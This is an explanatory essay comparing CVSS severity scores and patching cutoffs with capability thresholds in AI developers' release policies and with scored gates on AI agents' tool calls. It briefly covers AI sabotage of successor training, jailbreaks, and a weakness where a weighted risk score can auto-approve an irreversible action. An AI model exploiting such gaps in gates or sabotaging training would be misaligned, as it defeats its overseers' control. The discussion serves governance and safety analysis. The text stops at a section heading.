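# Vulnerability Severity Scores and What They Show About Threshold-Based Gating of AI Models and Agents

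## What a vulnerability severity score is and how it becomes a cutoff

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws on a scale from 0 to 10, and many organisations act on a flaw only when its rating reaches a fixed cutoff. AI developers have begun to use similarly coarse levels to decide what a model or an agent may do. The question is whether a coarse severity level is a sound basis for allowing or blocking an AI release or an agent's action.

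A release gate is a rule that once a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability, its developer may deploy it or develop it further only with certain safeguards. An action gate is a rule that allows, blocks or refers to a human each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, depending on the action's rated risk. Both kinds of gate are new, but security teams have used CVSS since 2005, so researchers have had time to check how well it works.

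### Who catalogues and scores a flaw

A vulnerability is a weakness in a program or device that lets an attacker do something the owner never meant to allow. Each publicly catalogued vulnerability has a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier. For example, CVE-2004-0230 is a flaw that lets an attacker disable a service over the internet with a specially crafted packet. People in the field use "CVE" for both the catalogue and a single entry in it.

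Several organisations contribute to a CVE entry. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the company that makes the software, may issue identifiers and score the flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes the entries with scores and other data added. Traditionally, according to NVD's *CVE FAQs*, a CNA or the CVE programme's own team issues the identifier and publishes a short description with links. NVD's analysts then read the public information about the flaw and choose CVSS values for it. They do not copy the vendor's values outright, and the public information is often vague, so one CVE can have two different scores.

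The scoring system belongs to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a non-profit organisation based in the United States. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues recount in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) that FIRST took over a scheme the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council had developed. Gueye and Mell (2021), in *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape*, date the first release to 2005, a complete overhaul to 2007 and version 3 to 2015. Version 3.1 followed in 2019 with minor changes. It matters most here because most of the rules and much of the research refer to it.

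### The eight base metrics

An assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions, called the base metrics, about the flaw, and a formula calculates the score from the answers. The table lists the metrics and their weights from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*.

| Metric | What the assessor decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote from the target an attacker can be | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
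| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85; Low 0.62 (0.68 if Scope is Changed); High 0.27 (0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether some other person has to take part, for example by opening a file | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
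| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary into other components | Unchanged or Changed; no weight of its own, but it switches the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information the attacker can read | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the system out of service | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

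The first four metrics describe how easy an attack is, and the last three describe how much damage it does. Scope, which was added in version 3, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary. That boundary is the edge of the area that one mechanism controls, such as an operating system or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code). A flaw that lets code inside a sandbox damage the machine outside it has a Changed scope.

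FIRST also tells assessors to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target well, including its general configuration and default defences. If the attack works only against a particular configuration, the assessor assumes the system has it. The score therefore rates a reasonable worst case. Anyone who publishes a score must also publish the answers behind it, in an abbreviated line called a vector string, which might begin AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R.

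### From answers to a number

The calculation has three parts. It begins with an impact sub-score (ISS), which combines the three kinds of damage:

- ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Scope then determines how the sub-score becomes an impact value:

- Scope Unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Scope Changed: Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

The ease of attack is a plain product:

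- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of Impact and Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if Scope is Changed, with a ceiling of 10. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0. The last step rounds up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1.

Each additional High among the three impact metrics adds less to the ISS, which is 0.56 with one High, 0.81 with two and 0.91 with three. The term raised to the fifteenth power takes about 0.6 points off the worst flaws with a Changed scope and almost nothing off mild ones. Damage counts for more than ease of exploitation because, with Scope Unchanged, Impact can reach 5.87 and Exploitability only 3.89. Impact therefore makes up about 60% of the highest possible total.

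FIRST sorts the scores into named bands. A score of 0 is None and anything above 0 but below 4.0 is Low. Medium starts at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0. FIRST treats the names as optional, but people often act on them rather than the numbers.

Some flaws let an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network, with no difficulty, no account and no help from a user. For such a flaw, all three impact metrics are High, so ISS is 1 − 0.44³, or 0.915, and Impact is 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, a Critical score. If the assessor decides that a user has to click on something first, the last factor in Exploitability drops from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability then falls to 2.84, and the score becomes 8.8, which is High.

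The same judgment about user interaction can move a score across the boundary between Medium and High. Cross-site scripting is a common website flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. In a typical case, the attack is remote and easy and needs no account, but the visitor has to do something first, such as click a link. It does limited damage to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability, and Scope is Changed because the harm crosses from the website to the browser. Such a flaw scores 6.1, Medium. If the assessor judges that the visitor does not have to do anything that counts as interaction, the score is 7.2, High.

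| Flaw | User Interaction | Impact | Exploitability | Before rounding | Score and band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control over the network | None | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.76 | 9.8, Critical |
| Full control over the network | Required | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.71 | 8.8, High |
| Cross-site scripting | Required | 2.73 | 2.84 | 6.01 (after × 1.08) | 6.1, Medium |
| Cross-site scripting | None | 2.73 | 3.89 | 7.14 (after × 1.08) | 7.2, High |

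Changing the answer for User Interaction, one of the eight metrics, moves these scores by a point or more, and the High band is only 1.9 points wide. Wunder and colleagues found that professional assessors were inconsistent on some metrics, including this one.

### Where the weights come from

FIRST's CVSS working group based the weights on its own judgement of severity, not on data about attacks. It assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities and sorted them into severity groups. It then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores for the different combinations of values fell in roughly the right groups.

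FIRST acknowledges that the fit is not exact. There are 2,592 possible combinations of answers but only 101 possible scores, and correcting the score for one combination tends to make others less accurate. The working group settled on a tolerance of half a point. In FIRST's example, a combination that experts regard as High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. A rule that acts on scores of 7.0 and above would miss a flaw at the bottom of that range, even if every assessor answered correctly.

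Later measurement suggests that the deviation is smaller than the stated tolerance of 0.5 points. In *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, the US standards agency NIST compared the scores with the closest scoring systems that agree completely with the recorded expert opinion. The average distance was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. NIST put the actual deviation from the severity groups at 0.20 points. This is good evidence that the formula represents the views of the people who maintain it, but it doesn't show whether those views track harm. A 2018 critique by Jonathan Spring and colleagues, cited by Wunder and colleagues, objected that the formula had no empirical or theoretical justification.

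Most real flaws also share a handful of scores. Gueye and Mell found this in 118,173 scores under version 2, for CVEs from 2005 to 2019, and 55,441 under version 3, for CVEs from 2015 to 2019. The scores cluster because most flaws are similar: attackers can reach them over the network, without much difficulty and usually without an account. If every combination of answers were equally common, the scores would spread over the range with a hump near the middle. Because they cluster, moving a cutoff by a tenth of a point may change nothing, or it may bring in thousands of flaws at once.

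### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST published CVSS version 4.0 in 2023. User Interaction now has three values, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists as None, Passive and Active. Separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to the systems behind it replace the Scope metric. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the base score now assumes the highest severity for threat and environment by default, until someone supplies better information. Supplemental metrics add background without changing the score. The scale still runs from 0 to 10.

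### Severity and risk

A base score describes how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how bad the result could be. Risk also depends on whether anyone is likely to attack, whether they can reach the flawed system, and what its owner would lose. A 9.8 flaw on a test machine in a locked room may be a smaller risk than a 6.1 flaw on a bank's login page.

The bodies that run the system accept this. NVD states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." FIRST takes the same position, as Wunder and colleagues report, and it recommends the score as one input among several. Its specification leaves each organisation to weigh factors such as the number of customers affected, the money at stake and any threat to life.

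CVSS can account for some of this through two optional groups of metrics that adjust the base score. One group covers the state of the threat (FIRST called these the temporal metrics before version 4.0), and the other covers the environment in which the system runs.

In version 3.1, the threat adjustment uses three multipliers, which reflect the maturity of the available attack code, whether a fix exists, and confidence in the report. If the flaw in the earlier example, which scored 9.8, has no proven attack code (0.91) and an official fix (0.95), its score becomes 9.8 × 0.91 × 0.95, which rounds up to 8.5. None of the multipliers is above 1, so the adjustment can't raise a score, and it can't lower one far. Even with all three multipliers at their lowest values, the same flaw scores 7.8, which is still rated High.

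The environmental metrics go further by letting a system's owner override any of the eight base answers and mark confidentiality, integrity or availability as more or less important. FIRST gives the example of a service that runs with administrator rights by default but with reduced rights at one organisation. If that organisation lowers all three impact answers from High to Low, a score of 9.8 falls to 7.3.

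These adjustments see little use, at least in public data. FIRST leaves the environmental metrics to system owners, who alone have the necessary facts, and notes that publishers typically give only the base metrics. As of December 2020, NVD did not provide either kind of adjusted score. Gueye and Mell used only base metrics in their study of the history of CVSS, partly because no extensive database of temporal scores existed. The score that scanners take from databases and that ends up in audit reports is therefore nearly always the base score, which assumes the worst case and does not account for threat or setting.

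### Rules that turn the score into a cutoff

Rule-makers have still attached consequences to that number. The clearest case is PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, which requires businesses that handle card data to scan their systems for vulnerabilities at least every three months. An external scan generally passes only if it finds no vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher, according to PCI SSC's *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*, a guidance page from the council that runs the standard. That cutoff is the bottom of the Medium band.

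Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate*, the documentation of a commercial scanning product, describes software that applies such a rule without any human judgement. The program looks for an NVD score under CVSS version 3.1, then 3.0, then 2.0, and calculates its own only if it finds none. Any finding that scores 4.0 or above fails, as do certain classes of flaw whatever their score, and one failed finding fails the whole scan.

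The council makes an exception to the cutoff for flaws that only cause denial of service. A flaw that lets a remote attacker shut down a service, with no effect on confidentiality or integrity, can score 7.5, well above the cutoff. But the council tells scanning firms in *How would an identified Denial of Service (DoS) vulnerability affect a company's* (2012) not to count such flaws as failures, because an outage does not expose card data. The score alone doesn't identify these flaws, so a scanner has to check the individual metrics to apply the exception.

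The British scheme Cyber Essentials, which certifies that organisations have basic protections in place, sets its cutoff higher. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's requirements for the scheme, NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), give organisations 14 days from an update's release to install it if it fixes a flaw with a CVSS version 3 base score of 7 or above. The same deadline applies if the vendor calls the flaw critical or high risk, or gives no details of its severity. That last provision is sensible, because otherwise organisations could skip an update whenever the vendor left out the severity. In April 2026, the scheme began to automatically fail organisations that don't meet its high-risk patching requirements, as Industrial News reported in *Cyber Essentials raises bar on cyber basics*.

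Changing one metric for the cross-site scripting flaw can change what these rules require. The flaw fails a payment-card scan whether it scores 6.1 or 7.2. Under Cyber Essentials, a score of 7.2 triggers a 14-day deadline, while a score of 6.1 does so only if the vendor has called the flaw high risk or left its severity unstated.

*BOD 19-02*, a binding 2019 directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave US federal agencies 15 days to fix a Critical flaw on a system exposed to the internet and 30 days to fix a High one. CISA used NVD's ratings where they existed. The assessor's answer on User Interaction, which separates a 9.8 from an 8.8, could therefore change the deadline by 15 days. CISA later said that "CVSS base scoring alone is insufficient to drive prioritization" and encouraged agencies to look first at whether attackers were already using a flaw.

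Three other tools are meant to supply what the base score leaves out. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which CISA set up in 2021, lists CVEs that attackers have exploited. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), by Spring and colleagues, is a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score.

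In June 2026 CISA replaced the federal deadlines with a new directive, which revoked the old one, as ExecutiveGov reported. Under the new directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the urgency of a fix depends on four questions: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. None of them requires a CVSS score. The payment-card and Cyber Essentials cutoffs remain in force.

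## How AI model releases and agent actions are gated

AI developers' release rules have most of the parts of a patching rule: a written description of what counts as dangerous, people who judge whether a model fits it, and stronger safeguards if it does. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make that judgment by weighing a mixed body of evidence, not by adding up a model's test results to get a score out of 10, as a formula like CVSS's would. Gates on agents' actions are closer to CVSS, since some calculate a score and compare it with a cutoff.

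### The written thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has four capability thresholds. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, which could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The team's weapon could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

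Another threshold covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage, for example by tampering with the training of their successors. The last covers automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend looks likely to speed up further. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double pace multiplies it by 81. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

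The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical needs them during development as well.

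Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind tests for warning signs below that level so that it has time to prepare.

### From test results to a decision

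Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, its staff argue whether it has in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August presents its argument as eight claims, starting with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

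Internal specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. Outside review is required if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

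Anthropic's classification of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is an example of such a decision. In the *System Card* (2026) published with the model, Anthropic treats it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, based largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had held that earlier judgement "with some uncertainty", so the decision on Opus 5.5 is also somewhat uncertain.

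In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results of an exercise in which experts worked with the model on two scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered.

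The time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, but the plans stayed poor. Bad judgement is a good reason to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold about replacing scarce experts, and Mowshowitz agreed with the decision. He complained, though, that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what higher number would have changed it, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

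Mowshowitz disagreed outright about automated research. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had tested Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic had the chance to edit its summary. By Mowshowitz's account, METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. He thought this should have triggered the threshold. The estimate is close to the cutoff of 2, but Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the pace of progress, so whether the threshold was crossed depends on which of the two was measured. In February, when Anthropic (2026) cleared Claude Opus 4.6 under an earlier version of this threshold, it acknowledged relying on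 assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The result also depends on the burden of proof. In August 2026 OpenAI tested Astra, an unreleased model, and announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached that conclusion within days, from internal evaluations and expert views. A developer that acts when it can't rule out a capability will act earlier than one that waits for a demonstration, even if their written thresholds are the same.

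### The safeguards that follow

Once a model counts as CB-1, Anthropic applies a set of protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate programs called classifiers screen conversations and block dangerous requests and answers, though trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, prompts that get around the safeguards. Security controls are meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. At CB-2, Anthropic would extend protections at least this strong to more kinds of use and tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

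Crossing a threshold therefore rarely prevents a model's release and more often determines who may use which version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical or security work have to apply. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier Fable models. For cybersecurity, it temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests its classifiers block.

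Anthropic's own policy is more binding in some parts than in others. For each threshold, it lists what the company plans to do in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. At CB-2, the industry column calls for safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry column on its own, because a developer that paused while others went ahead might leave the world less safe. For models that cross the automated-research threshold, it does commit to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause. This is much looser than the payment-card rule, under which a single finding of 4.0 fails the scan.

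### What the law requires

Frameworks like these began as voluntary policies and became a foundation for legislation, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state law does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

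Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which asks them to define tiers of risk and state which risks they would accept.

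These laws leave the cutoff to the developer. California's law sets figures for a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident), but the developer decides what ability in a model would bring such an incident close, which tests would reveal that ability and how strong the evidence has to be. Anthropic handles the statutory definitions in compliance documents separate from its own thresholds. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, which covers the Californian and European rules and is still based on the Preparedness Framework.

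### How an action gate works

An agent acts by writing a tool call, which names a function and supplies the details it needs. For example, a call to send an email includes the address and the text. Other software then runs the call. An action gate rates the call before it runs. The gate can then allow the call, block it or ask a human, and some gates can also change it.

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, describe a gate of this kind in detail. AURA stands for Agent Autonomy Risk Assessment, and it gives each action a score from 0 to 100. First a language model works out the contexts of the action, for example that the website is untrusted or that nobody has verified the user. It then picks the dimensions of risk that apply, such as consent, privacy or reversibility. Some dimensions are fixed and others depend on the field or the action. One suggested split gives half the weight to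 universal dimensions, 40% to those of the field and 10% to those of the single action. The language model then scores each dimension in each context from 0 to 1, and a person can correct the scores. The total, called gamma, is a weighted average:

- Gamma = Σ (weight of the dimension × its average score across contexts)
- Normalised gamma = 100 × gamma ÷ the sum of the dimension weights

Contexts can have weights of their own, which the average in the first line takes into account. The normalised score then falls into a band. Satta Chiris and Mishra offer these as a sample:

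| Normalised gamma | Label | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | Low | Approves the action automatically |
| 30 to 60 | Medium | Applies safeguards that fit where the risk lies |
| 60 to 100 | High | Sends the action to a human |

Elsewhere, the paper lists a default rule that blocks actions scoring 60 or above, so the same score can delay an action under one setting and block it under another.

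In the worked example, an agent tries to submit a sign-up form containing personal data to an untrusted website on behalf of an unverified user. The highest scores are 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility, and the overall score is 58. The gate pauses the agent, prompts the user to confirm the email address and requires a one-time code before the form is submitted.

A score of 58 is just under the threshold for human review. If AURA weighted the five dimensions in this example equally, raising the consent score from 0.80 to 0.90 would bring the total to exactly 60. A language model could easily give either consent score. AURA's scorer can pick any point on a scale, whereas a CVSS assessor chooses between defined answers.

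AURA also stores past decisions. If an action exactly matches an earlier one, the gate reuses the old score, and for a near match it rescores only the contexts that differ. If a user keeps approving sign-ups, the gate can start allowing low-risk ones without asking. This saves time and avoids pointless prompts, but one careless approval can carry over to many later actions.

### Rating by reversibility and impact

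Many action gates give extra weight to whether an action is reversible. A mistaken draft takes a few minutes to fix, but money wired by mistake may be impossible to recover. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) includes reversibility in a score for financial institutions. The score rates a whole agent by its tools, rather than rating each call, and determines how much testing the agent needs before it may run.

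| Kind of tool | Weight | Added to the final score per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reads from an outside service | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Writes, reversibly (drafts, staging databases) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Writes, irreversibly (trades, credit decisions, wire transfers) | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The tool weights add up to a tool score T, with a ceiling of 20. The other two ingredients are impact (I), from 1 to 10, and autonomy (A), which runs from 1, where a human approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The formula is:

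- R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or above are in Tier 1 and face the hardest tests, including attempts to hijack them with malicious instructions. Those that score at least 15.2 but below 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. A trade-execution agent with I = 10, A = 5 and T = 13 scores 30 + 5.2 = 35.2. An agent that reports on a bank's capital scores 29.0. If its tool score were lower by 2.5 points, the weight of one reversible write tool, its total would be 28.0 and it would be in Tier 2.

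Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj put a ceiling on T for a good reason. One of their sample agents has 60 tools that only read internal data, and adding up the weights would rank it with the most dangerous agents. With the ceiling, it scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3. But the ceiling also means that tools can add at most 8 points, however dangerous they are. An agent with four wire-transfer tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 2 would score 10.4, which is also Tier 3. That impact rating would clearly be wrong for an agent that moves money, but the formula can't correct it. A safe result therefore depends on the manager of the business line, who sets the impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate, who countersigns it.

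### Why a score should not override a prohibition

A weighted average lets a low score on one dimension offset a high score on another. Suppose an action in AURA scores 1.0 on reversibility, because nothing can undo it, and 0 on four other dimensions of equal weight. Its total is 20, so the gate approves it automatically under the sample bands.

Satta Chiris and Mishra partly anticipate this by also scoring how unevenly the risk is spread, on a second scale from 0 to 100. They recommend a targeted review when the total is low but one or two factors dominate. The action above would score 80 for unevenness, but that score helps only if the gate checks it before acting on the total.

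A fixed prohibition is a simpler remedy. If an organisation never wants an agent to delete backups or send more than a certain sum, the gate can check for those actions first and refuse them whatever their score. AURA allows such rules, and they usually override its other safeguards. The payment-card scanner in the previous section similarly fails certain classes of flaw at any CVSS score.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj want the system to block every agent that relies, directly or through others, on the output of an agent that fails its tests. They considered using a score that adds 15 penalty points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one, with a block at 15. But three blocked agents also add up to 15, so the result would depend on the exact size of the penalties. They kept the points as a measure of severity and based the block on a fixed rule instead. In a simulation with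 17 agents, one failure blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. They also kept an agent's tier out of the decision, since a cutoff on the total score could shut down the riskiest agents even when nothing had gone wrong.

### Agents that patch by severity

A CVSS cutoff can serve as the action gate for an agent that installs security updates. A company might tell the agent to patch any flaw scoring 7.0 or above immediately and leave the rest for a weekly human review. A disagreement over how to score one metric could then determine whether a flaw is patched immediately or waits up to a week for review.

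The score in this arrangement measures the danger of the flaw, but the agent is about to install an update, which carries its own risks. An update to a hospital's scheduling system could take it offline during working hours, and a base score of 9.8 doesn't reflect that risk. A gate built like AURA would check whether the agent can roll the update back and what depends on the system, but it might then delay an urgent fix because the installation looks risky. A patching agent needs both ratings, and someone has to decide in advance which takes priority when a critical flaw is on a machine that can't safely be taken offline.

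## The case for fixed severity levels

If a hospital decides in advance when its patching agent may take a server offline, nobody has to settle the question during an attack. The case for fixed levels in AI starts from the same idea, that a developer should decide which abilities would be too dangerous before it builds a model that has them. Once the model exists, the developer has already paid for it, and competitors may be about to release theirs.

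### Deciding before the pressure starts

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, calls such rules if-then commitments. He gives their general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." A developer that can't put Y in place in time delays the model.

Karnofsky calls X a tripwire. In his main example, a model crosses it if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting that advice. It would also have to store the model where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

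METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published under the organisation's earlier name, ARC Evals, explains the reasoning behind such policies. METR wanted each developer to write down which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, what protections it relied on, how it would catch early warnings, whether it was prepared to pause, and how others could check all this. It hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. These groups disagree about when dangerous models will arrive but can agree on what to do if one does.

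Anthropic had adopted the first such policy a week earlier, in September 2023, with advice from METR. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever a model's abilities got ahead of the required safety measures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic planned to test a model each time the model's effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind its abilities) had grown fourfold, and to set the tests to trip at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become a real concern. A model that narrowly avoided tripping the tests would still be below that level by a factor of about 1.5 at the next round.

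Some evidence suggests that the commitment changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky later joined the company, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he says Anthropic would not have achieved its resistance to jailbreaks without the policy. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into live products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers' complaints and requests for exemptions. A published goal gave all these departments a reason to cooperate. However, Karnofsky is judging a policy he helped to design, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

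He is more critical of the higher levels. Declaring that a model had reached one would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but this incentive is a serious flaw in the argument from commitment. A more severe consequence commits the company more firmly, but it also gives staff a stronger reason to find that a model hasn't reached the level. Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause in February 2026.

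### Audit and coordination

Outsiders such as auditors can also check a test result against a published level. They can do little with an unexplained judgement except ask whether it sounds reasonable. The forum post *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* lists as one benefit that outsiders can better predict what AI companies will do. Karnofsky saw voluntary promises as only a beginning, and expected that if-then commitments would in the long run need qualified external auditors and the backing of regulation.

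When Anthropic (2023) announced its policy, it hoped for a "race to the top" among competitors. If every leading developer had to solve the same safety problems before releasing a stronger model, they would compete to solve them. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Under its first policy, Anthropic also measured a model's danger against a world without other companies' language models, so it could not use a rival's dangerous release to justify its own. Its current policy no longer rules out that argument.

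METR saw from the start that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if the risk from others was unacceptably high, provided it told its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic changed its policy instead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Companies had quickly copied the form of the policy, but this did not keep its most demanding promise in place.

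### Cheap tests for every case

A fixed level is useful only if someone can afford to check every model or action against it. Karnofsky's ideal test for the weapons tripwire is to give novices an AI model and see whether they can build the weapon, which is out of the question. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute. More cheaply, they could have a human expert play the part of a future AI in a chat with the participants, then turn the transcripts into automated questions. The cheapest test is a quiz on biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on the quiz is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, so the developer can reserve the expensive tests for models that do well.

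This worked while models were weak. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. For the most capable models, the argument that fixed levels are quick and easy to apply is therefore much weaker in biology. It is stronger for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. A committee could not meet to review each call, but a program can instantly compare it with a cutoff.

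### Turning three companies' thresholds into common floors

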